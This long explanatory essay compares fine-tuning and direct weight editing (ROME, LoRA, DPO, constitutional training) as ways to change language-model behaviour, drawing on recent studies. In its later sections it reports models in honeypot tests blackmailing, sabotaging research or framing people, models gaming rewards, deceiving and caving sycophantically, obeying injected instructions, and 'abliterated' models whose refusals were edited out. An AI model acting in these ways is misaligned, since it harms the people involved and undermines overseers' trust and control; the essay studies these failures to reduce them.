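# Fine-Tuning and Direct Weight Editing as Ways to Control a Language Model

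## What fine-tuning and direct weight editing do to a model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. A small model has about half a billion weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Developers often want to change a model after training, for example because a fact has gone out of date or because the model complies with a kind of request it should refuse. Two families of methods make such changes in the weights themselves. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of what it should do. Direct weight editing changes chosen weights by amounts computed from a formula or from an analysis of the model's internals.

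### One request, two procedures

Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from lying on instruction. The model answers a general-knowledge question correctly when a user simply asks it, but incorrectly when the prompt includes an instruction to deceive.

Most of the work in fine-tuning is preparing the examples. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recipe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They collected conversations that begin with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's first message) pushing the model towards deception and end with an honest reply. In one, the system prompt tells the model to act as a car mechanic who plays down brake faults. The user asks whether the model has any deceptive goals, and it admits to the instruction. Without needing to know which weights mattered, the team trained on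 up to 5,000 conversations from a set, sixteen at a time, so one pass through 5,000 conversations made a little over 300 small adjustments to the weights.

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a direct edit that needs no example replies. They wrote two versions of each of 25 general-knowledge questions, one with an instruction to answer falsely and one with an instruction to answer truthfully. They ran the model on both versions, recorded which internal signals were much stronger when it was told to lie, and picked out the 4% of weights in each matrix that contributed most to passing on those signals. Then they multiplied those weights by a fixed factor and saved the result. Across five models with three to eight billion weights, the mean rate of honest answers when told to lie rose from 63.0% to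 84.9%.

These figures do not show which method works better. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their comparison because it needs labelled replies and gradients, and so has different resource requirements. Casademunt and colleagues instead scored their models on questions about topics that Chinese developers train their models to censor. With honesty training, one eight-billion-weight model went from stating 26% of the known facts to stating 73%, over ten attempts per question. The training used a variant of the data in which the model judges the honesty of its own previous reply.

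Both studies also produced unintended effects. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data with no honesty content also made the censored models more truthful. Four of the models with the lying edit became 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to produce false statements that users wanted for legitimate reasons.

### What the weights compute

Weights sit in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W turns an input vector x (a list of numbers) into an output vector y = Wx: each coordinate of x multiplies one column of W, and y is the sum of the results. The lying edit gives the weight in row i and column j the score |W_ij| × c_j, where c_j is the contrast of input coordinate j. This contrast is positive only if the coordinate's average activity under the orders to lie is more than about 2.7 times its activity under the honest instructions. The edit then multiplies the top-scoring 4% of weights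 by 1 + α. An α of −0.5 halves a weight, −1 sets it to zero, and anything below −1 flips its sign.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, that vector has 896 numbers. It passes through a stack of layers, 24 in this model, and each layer adds two things to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

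h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from the MLP layer, which processes every token separately. The running vector h is the residual stream. Layers add to it and never replace it, so whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers to read, or to cancel. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

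MLP layers are the usual target of direct edits. They hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, supplied a way of reading them that later editing work took up. An MLP layer in its basic form has two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. Take the first matrix as a list of keys k and the second as a list of values v, and the layer computes

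m = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Each key works as a pattern detector. When the input matches it, x·k is large and the layer adds the corresponding value vector to the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many keys as the residual stream has numbers, so it holds thousands of key-value pairs (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and another to fragments about television shows.

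In the same experiments, a typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it. This is evidence against the view that each key holds one fact, like an entry in a dictionary. Meng and colleagues use a looser version of the key-value idea, treating the second matrix as one associative memory that maps whole patterns of activity to outputs. They make no claim about single neurons.

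### How training finds a change

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. When the training data are example replies, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted text, so it is small when that text is likely. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of examples. A full pass through the data is an epoch. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares the weights to knobs that a numerical optimiser turns, while the engineer picks the architecture, the data and the loss. Reinforcement learning works the same way, except that the gradient comes from a reward.

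Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so engineers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W′ = W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix of 896 rows and 4,864 columns, LoRA at rank 32 trains about 184,000 numbers instead of 4.4 million. Casademunt and colleagues used rank 32 on seven matrices in every layer. After training, the engineer can add BA into W, so B and A don't have to be kept as separate matrices.

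### Where the line between the two methods runs

Either method ends in the same kind of object, a weight difference Δ, the new weights minus the old. The methods differ in how the engineer arrives at Δ. In fine-tuning, Δ is the accumulated result of many gradient steps over a dataset. In direct weight editing, a formula or an analysis of the model's internals determines Δ. (A newer source of such edits is weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads and writes another network's weights without gradient descent.)

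The terms "model editing" and "knowledge editing" can be confusing because they usually refer to the task of changing one thing in a model and leaving the rest as it was, by whatever method. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into four families: regularisation, which is fine-tuning with limits on how it may disturb the model; meta-learning, which trains an auxiliary network to produce edits; direct model editing; and architectural strategies, which add new parts to the network. Fine-tuning can therefore be a way of doing "model editing" without being direct weight editing.

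Many methods fall near the line between fine-tuning and direct weight editing. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng and colleagues, first uses gradient descent to find a vector that would make the model output the new fact if a certain MLP layer produced it. A formula then computes the change to the weight matrix. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists gradient-optimised target vectors among the ingredients of this whole class of editors. ROME is therefore not gradient-free, but it still counts as direct editing because gradient descent changes only the vector, not the weights.

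In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) use ordinary fine-tuning, with epochs and batches, but confine it to a small part of the network. In Llama 3 8B, they train only one MLP matrix in layer 22. The procedure is training, but it changes no more of the model than a ROME edit does. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) mentions learned networks that turn a gradient into an edit, which are even harder to classify as fine-tuning or direct editing. Some developers use both methods in turn. The "abliterated" models that Casademunt and colleagues tested were made by directly editing the weights to remove a direction associated with refusals, then lightly fine-tuning the model to repair the damage.

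Prompting and activation steering, by contrast, do not change the weights. A prompt adds instructions to the text. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity, often the residual stream, while the model runs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested both as ways to keep models from lying when instructed to. The mean honest rate was 77.4% with a system prompt that called for honesty, 78.7% with a steering vector added at one layer, and 84.9% with the weight edit. On two of the five models, the difference between the edit and the best alternative was within noise.

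In practice, the methods differ in who can undo them. Anyone who controls the system prompt can delete an instruction from it, and steering works only where the operator's software adds the vector on every run. A weight change is saved in the model file, so every copy of the file includes it. Weight editing can also be combined with prompting. On a second problem, in which the model was ordered to give sexist answers, the edit cut the mean rate of sexist replies from 57.9% to 24.3%, and the edit together with a fairness prompt cut it to 11.9%.

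### Measuring the size of a weight difference

The simplest measure is the number of weights that differ. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) counted these for several methods of teaching Qwen2.5-0.5B six small tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words into French, from sixteen examples per task. The figures are medians over completed runs, shown with mean accuracy.

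| Method | Weights changed | Share of the model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 494,018,107 | 99.997% | 86.5% |
| LoRA on two matrices per layer | 22,020,064 | 4.457% | 87.9% |
| Rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix | 4,358,143 | 0.882% | 88.2% |
| Edit written by the language model Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 0.002% | 88.5% |

The counts differ by a factor of almost 60,000 and the accuracies by two points.

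Rank is a second way to measure a change. A rank-one change is the product of one column vector and one row vector. In an 896 by 4,864 matrix, it alters practically all 4.4 million entries, yet 5,760 numbers are enough to specify it. A LoRA update of rank 32 is a sum of 32 such products. Rank can't be used to identify the method that produced a change, either, because the rank-one update in the table came from gradient descent, while ROME computes its rank-one updates from a formula.

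The third measure is the overall size of the difference, usually the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. It measures how far the weights moved but not in which direction, which matters a great deal. As a control for the edits by Claude Fable 5.1, Skianis and Likas made random edits to the same matrices, with the same norm and number of changed entries. They compared the shift each edit caused in the residual stream with the shift caused by putting the sixteen examples in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, Claude Fable 5.1's edits averaged 0.70 and the random edits averaged 0.04.

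Editing a very small share of a model's weights can greatly change its performance. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises experiments in which Takehi and colleagues had a language model edit 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016%. Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The key-value picture shows how so few weights can matter. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one key-value unit consists of three vectors of 896 numbers, two for the key and one for the value, so rewriting a unit changes at most 2,688 weights. But the unit can add its value vector at every token where the key responds, and all later layers work with the result.

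Edits that change few weights can also have unwanted effects. In 16 runs by Skianis and Likas in which Gemini 4 Argon wrote the edits, accuracy on the other five tasks fell by 13 points on average, and two of those runs changed only 4,478 weights each. Yet an edit to 118 million weights in Mistral-7B did not change its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The number of changed weights can also include some whose change has little or no effect. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues always rescaled 4% of each matrix, but rescaling only the weights with positive scores gave the full benefit (85.0% honest answers), and rescaling only the near-zero weights that filled the rest of the 4% gave 65.1%, close to the unedited model.

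### Four tests of a changed model

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, so researchers judge the change by what the model does afterwards. An edit by Meng and colleagues illustrates the usual tests. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to give medicine as Pierre Curie's area of work. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so this edit replaces (Pierre Curie, area of work, physics) with (Pierre Curie, area of work, medicine). The new fact is deliberately false because the unedited model gives it a low probability, which means the test measures a substantial change rather than a small boost to an answer that was already likely.

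Success on the target measures whether the edit worked. For example, if an edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model should continue "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". The standard varies. Meng and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's first choice on one dataset, but on another, CounterFact, it only had to be more probable than the true answer.

A model could pass a test of an edit by repeating one word after one prompt, so tests should also check generalisation, meaning whether the change carries over to rewordings and related cases. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL said that Curie collaborated with a fellow physician and credited Curie with the first vaccine. After an edit by KE, which uses a trained auxiliary network, the model mentioned books on medicine in response to one prompt but still mentioned the discovery of polonium in response to another.

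To test locality, Meng and colleagues looked at Robert Millikan, another physicist. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrongly called him an astronomer. Locality compares the edited model with the original, so an edit passes if the model keeps this wrong answer. After an edit with ROME, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, but after an edit with KE or a similar method, MEND, it placed him in medicine. The test's difficulty depends on the comparison questions. On questions about randomly drawn facts, every method scored within about a point of the unedited model. On CounterFact, where the comparison questions are about similar subjects, a version of MEND trained for that dataset scored 100% on the edited fact and 97.0% on paraphrases, but only 5.5% on the similar subjects.

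Retained general ability is whether the model still performs as it did on tasks unrelated to the change, such as writing, calculating and translating. KE clearly failed here, since the edited model's text about Curie broke down into repetitions of the word "medicine". Damage is often less obvious, so Yang and colleagues test edited models on school mathematics, exam questions and translation, and Skianis and Likas measure perplexity and accuracy on science questions.

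Mazzia and colleagues call the first three tests reliability, generality and locality, and note that other researchers call them efficacy, paraphrase and specificity. Their own fourth property is efficiency, the resources needed to make the edit.

All four tests apply to behaviour as well as to facts. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built the lying edit from one prompt format and tested it on other single-turn formats, four models averaged 95.8% honest answers. In conversations of several turns, two of the four answered honestly less often than before the edit. But generalisation is harder to separate from locality here than in the Pierre Curie example. A request for a false statement in a short story partly resembles an order to lie, so whoever writes the test has to decide whether the edit should affect it. The drop of 8 to 29 points on legitimate requests counts as a failure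 of locality only if the test writer decides that the edit should not affect those requests.

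## The case for training on data

Most people can tell a request for a lie in a short story from an order to deceive a customer, but nobody has a formula for the difference, let alone one that specifies which weights to change. A developer can fine-tune a model without one by putting both kinds of request in the training set, with a cooperative reply to the first and an honest reply to the second. Gradient descent then finds weights that fit both kinds of example.

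Advocates of training argue that the developer need not know where in the network a behaviour sits, because the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would help. They also argue that examples can convey judgements that people find easier to make than to define, and that training generalises to cases missing from the training data. This generalisation is necessary because no developer can list every situation in which a model might misbehave, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Claude Why*.

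An early test of that last claim had mixed results. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the original work on instruction fine-tuning used 62 datasets of instructions and responses, left out one type of task, such as translation, and then tested the model on it. Models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights got better at the omitted type of task, but models with 8 billion or fewer got worse, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity.

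### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers. The loss is the negative logarithm described earlier, summed over the answer's tokens. A wanted token with a probability of 10% adds 2.30, and one with a probability of 50% adds 0.69. At each token, the gradient raises the score of the wanted token and lowers the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so a 200-token answer supplies 200 corrections.

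*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using 939,104 prompts at this stage to train OLMo 2, an open model. With batches of 128 prompts, each pass through the data updates the weights about 7,300 times. Training on preferences came next, followed by reinforcement learning.

One reason for the later stages is that supervised fine-tuning only gives the model text to copy. The model's own bad answers never appear in the data, so the training doesn't directly discourage them. A training plan reprinted in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes this argument about sycophancy, meaning here that the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. According to the plan, transcripts of firm answers give the model something to imitate but leave its tendency to cave in largely unchanged.

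### Preference training and the DPO loss

Preference training uses judgements that one answer is better than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

In the older method, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores r that agree with the picks, usually on the assumption that

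P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting version, the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model. For any reward r, the language model that does best under this penalised objective gives answer y to prompt x the probability

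π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Since Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. The remaining terms are probabilities that the language model and its reference copy supply themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts them into a loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

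L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

The sycophancy plan uses this loss with β = 0.1. The prompt is a question, the model's first answer and a stock rebuttal ("Are you sure?"). In the preferred continuation the model keeps its answer, and in the rejected one it concedes. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose training brings the log-ratios to +2 for the preferred continuation and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred continuation is then about 7.4 times as likely as before training, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The bracket equals 2 − (−3) = 5, multiplying by β gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474.

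The gradient for this pair also shrinks. It contains the factor β · σ(−0.5), which is 0.038, compared with 0.05 at the start, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly affect training less. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate. A larger β makes training level off sooner. At β = 0.5, the same two log-ratios would give a loss of 0.079.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so training can lower it while making the preferred answer less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −6, for example, also give a loss of 0.474. One researcher's proposal in the study by Chen and colleagues avoids DPO for this reason. It cites a case in which training on a small set of preference pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

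### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained on a score for each one. A common version samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the update makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. One score for a whole answer carries less information than a target for every token, but it requires only a way to recognise a good answer, so nobody has to write one.

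For maths and code, a program can check the answers, and the OLMo 2 developers used such checks as rewards. For conduct, another language model can act as judge. Training can reinforce any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Kutasov and colleagues say their own methods would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards in an environment where doing so raises its score.

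### Turning a written specification into training data

The best-known specification of this sort is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), written by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. The previous version was a list of standalone principles, but this one mostly explains reasons and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand why it should act in a certain way to judge new situations well, because specific rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

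A document like Claude's constitution would be hard to express as a formula over weights. According to Anthropic, Claude itself turns the constitution into training data: documents that help a model learn it, conversations where it is relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. The replies can be used for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings for preference training.

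Kutasov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describe one such dataset. They split the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user wants help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Claude drafted and then improved the user's message, and wrote a reply with an extra system prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Finally, Claude was given the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit it as closely as possible.

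The team tested the resulting models on "honeypots", invented scenarios in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. With the full procedure, the model misbehaved in about 1% of runs. Without the final rewriting, it misbehaved in 19%. When the team kept that step but didn't improve the user's message, the rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full procedure's rate.

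Outside researchers have built similar pipelines. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one that began by training a model on synthetic documents about a constitution's rules, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers then had the open model gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, discarded answers that broke the rules, and trained on the rest with the constitution removed from the prompt. After that training, the model has to follow the rules from its weights, without the instructions. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking each answer against the constitution.

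Extra training can change a model regardless of the text's content, so a fair test of a specification needs a comparison. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) makes one by running Claude's constitution and an invented handbook on careful work through nearly the same pipeline. The handbook copies the constitution's tone and structure but contains nothing about ethics, honesty or AI.

Informal evidence also suggests that such training leaves a long text in the weights without anyone choosing where to put it. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of Claude's values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was part of the training, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*.

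### Ten faults in small models

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of whether training can remove a chosen fault. They tested ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals), in open models with two to seven billion weights. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Agents could not use test data or have a stronger model write the replies.

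The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks, and if a method failed to improve on even one of them, its total score was zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

Nearly all of this was training in the sense used here. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, 28% on preference training and 14% on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Reinforcement learning was rare because it didn't fit into 30 minutes. About a quarter of the methods added activation steering. The winning sycophancy method used steering to produce cleaner targets for the model to learn from, so the change to the weights still came from training. The jailbreak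 methods are an exception. They combined fine-tuning with edits to the model's refusal direction, so their result isn't evidence for training alone.

The winning method for reducing deception shows how carefully training examples can be designed. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, would answer a question correctly but then contradict itself when the user offered a tip for a pleasing answer or gave it a false statement to continue. The agent collected the answers the model gave without pressure and trained it to repeat them under pressure, using 2,000 to 2,600 examples in all. This closed 82% of the gap. The best idea from a human researcher used the same basic approach. The agent also trained only the attention matrices and froze the MLP layers, citing earlier work by Geva and colleagues, on the theory that the MLP layers store facts. A developer can train a model without knowing where a behaviour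 is located in it, but a guess may still be useful.

The improvements carried over to tests that the agents had never seen. For every fault, the best method beat the original model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, and the score for obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Small models had failed to generalise to a new type of task, but these results show a narrower kind of generalisation, because the fault stayed the same and only the setting changed.

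Each winner's score is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The models also followed instructions less well after training on each of the ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on general ability did not flag these drops because its samples were too small to detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. Nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

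A follow-up experiment on sycophancy suggests that the form of the training signal can matter more than the training examples. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could construct any data they liked, and 6.0% when they could only pick from public datasets. Agents that could also train the model to match the full token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself reached 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. Each condition was a single run on a single model.

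Results on frontier models suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Here the agent could create data but not change the training method. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised for that audit, so the comparison is weak evidence about overall alignment.

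### What a dataset leaves open

Critics of training object that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and the developer doesn't choose which one the model learns. The deception method had to deal with this problem, because a model trained to keep its answer whatever the user appends may learn to ignore all appended text, including a harmless formatting request.

Tests can leave the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the training made the model worse.

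Checking each training example doesn't solve the problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every example showed behaviour that was right in its context, but fine-tuning taught models to behave the same way in contexts where it was wrong. On tests of gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Models can also learn unintended behaviour from preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training and finds that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and that later reinforcement learning did not remove it.

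The outcome also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a model on the same insecure code, a dataset known for causing emergent misalignment. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. This seems to me the hardest finding for advocates of training to answer, because even a perfect description of the data would not tell us what the model will learn from it.

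Advocates accept that a model can draw different lessons from the same examples, but argue that broader data and stated reasons leave fewer wrong lessons for it to learn. The deception method used matched pairs of prompts to do this. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one contained a true statement, which the model had to affirm, and the other a false statement, which it had to correct. A model that ignored the statement would fail on one prompt of every pair. About 55% of the methods in the study by Chen and colleagues used matched examples of some kind.

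The main evidence that training on stated reasons helps comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the honeypot tests and in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated replies to similar scenarios under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often explained its actions in terms of its values. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a training set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

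Training on 3 million tokens from the difficult-advice dataset matched that last figure, even though the user faces the dilemma in those conversations and the assistant only advises. The resulting model also did better on a wider audit than models trained on imitations of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

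These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. A reply that gives good reasons is probably better in other ways too, and the rewriting step, which had such a large effect, could have improved all of them at once. The evidence for breadth is cleaner, though the effect is smaller. Kutasov and colleagues took existing reinforcement learning exercises, kept the users' requests unchanged, and added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Behaviour on the honeypots, where models do use tools, improved faster.

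Broader data still covers only the situations its makers thought of. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss.

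## The case for editing weights directly

In fine-tuning, gradient descent determines the new weights. Advocates of direct editing want engineers to choose them instead. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) contrast their method with "traditional opaque fine-tuning approaches". They hope a better understanding of networks will lead to more transparent ways to edit, control and audit models.

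Supporters of direct editing argue that an engineer who understands part of a network can specify which matrix to change, which input should trigger the new output, and what that output should be. One sentence stating the new fact can be enough data for an edit. Computing the edit for one fact takes seconds, and a short formula gives the new value of every altered weight, so another engineer can check or reproduce the edit.

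Mazzia and colleagues add a practical reason for editing weights. When a deployed model makes a mistake, the company can retrain it, which is expensive, or write a rule that overrides its answer to that question. The rule leaves other answers unchanged, but it fails when a user rephrases the question. The goal of weight editing is a correction that is nearly as local as the rule and still works after rephrasing.

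### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, as an associative memory. Given an input vector k (the key), the matrix returns Wk. To make it return v (the value) instead, an engineer can add any change Δ to W that satisfies Δk = r, where r = v − Wk is the residual. Many changes satisfy this condition because W has thousands of columns and the condition concerns only one input. ROME chooses the one that least alters the outputs for other keys.

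Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the keys that W already handles. Adding Δ to W shifts the output for each of them, and the total squared disturbance is

D = ‖Δk₁‖² + ‖Δk₂‖² + …

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Each row of Δ contributes to D separately. Write row i as a column vector d. Its contribution is dᵀCd, where the raised T turns a column into a row and

C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which records how active each coordinate is and which coordinates are active together. The row must also satisfy dᵀk = rᵢ, where rᵢ is coordinate i of the residual. At the minimum, the gradient of dᵀCd, which is 2Cd, has to be a multiple of the gradient of dᵀk, which is k. So d is a multiple of C⁻¹k, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The condition dᵀk = rᵢ fixes that multiple at rᵢ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Stacking the rows gives the ROME edit:

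Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying Δ by k gives r, as required. The edit has rank one because it is the column r times a single row. Multiplying C by a constant does not change Δ, so the engineer can estimate C from a sample of keys.

Meng and colleagues derive the formula slightly differently. They assume that pre-training left W as the best least-squares fit to all the old key-value pairs, and require the new pair to fit exactly. Under that assumption, the two derivations minimise the same quantity. But pre-training minimises errors in predicting text and never solves this least-squares problem, so the assumption is an idealisation that needs to be tested.

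### A two-by-two example

Suppose a memory has two inputs and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every output equals its input. The key is k = (1, 1) and the desired output is v = (1, 3). W maps k to (1, 1), so r = (0, 2). The first output is already correct, so only the second row of W has to change.

If we ignore the other keys and make the smallest possible change to W, C in the formula is the identity matrix. Then kᵀC⁻¹k = 2, and the second row of Δ is 2 × (1, 1) / 2 = (1, 1). The new second row of W is (1, 2), which gives 3 for the key (1, 1). But the edit also changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

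Now suppose the memory already holds five keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25, and the second row of Δ is 2 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.4, 1.6). The edited key still gets the right output, because 0.4 and 1.6 add to 2. The shift for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.4, while the shift for the rarer key (0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.6. Over all five keys, the squared disturbance falls from 5 to 3.2, even though the Frobenius norm of the edit rises from 1.41 to 1.65.

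Some summaries of ROME leave the matrix C out of the formula. For example, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a formula for the minimum-size edit and note that it has no explicit mechanism for protecting other facts. ROME as Meng and colleagues define it does have such a mechanism, though it protects the keys only on average.

### Where the key, the value and the covariance come from

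Suppose the edit should change the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The key k is the activity inside the MLP layer, just after the non-linearity, at the last token of "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues use layer 18 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, which they chose by causal tracing, a way of testing which internal activity a correct answer depends on. The activity varies with the text before the name, so they average it over 20 short random openings. Without the openings, the combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

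To find v, they replace the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and run the rest of the model. They adjust the trial vector by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Paris". A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

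For C, they run Wikipedia articles through the model and record the layer's key at every token until they have 100,000 keys. They reuse this sample for every edit to that layer.

Once C has been computed, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU. On CounterFact, the edited model preferred the new answer on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. These are good results for a method that starts from one sentence, and they suggest that W behaves enough like an associative memory for the formula to be useful.

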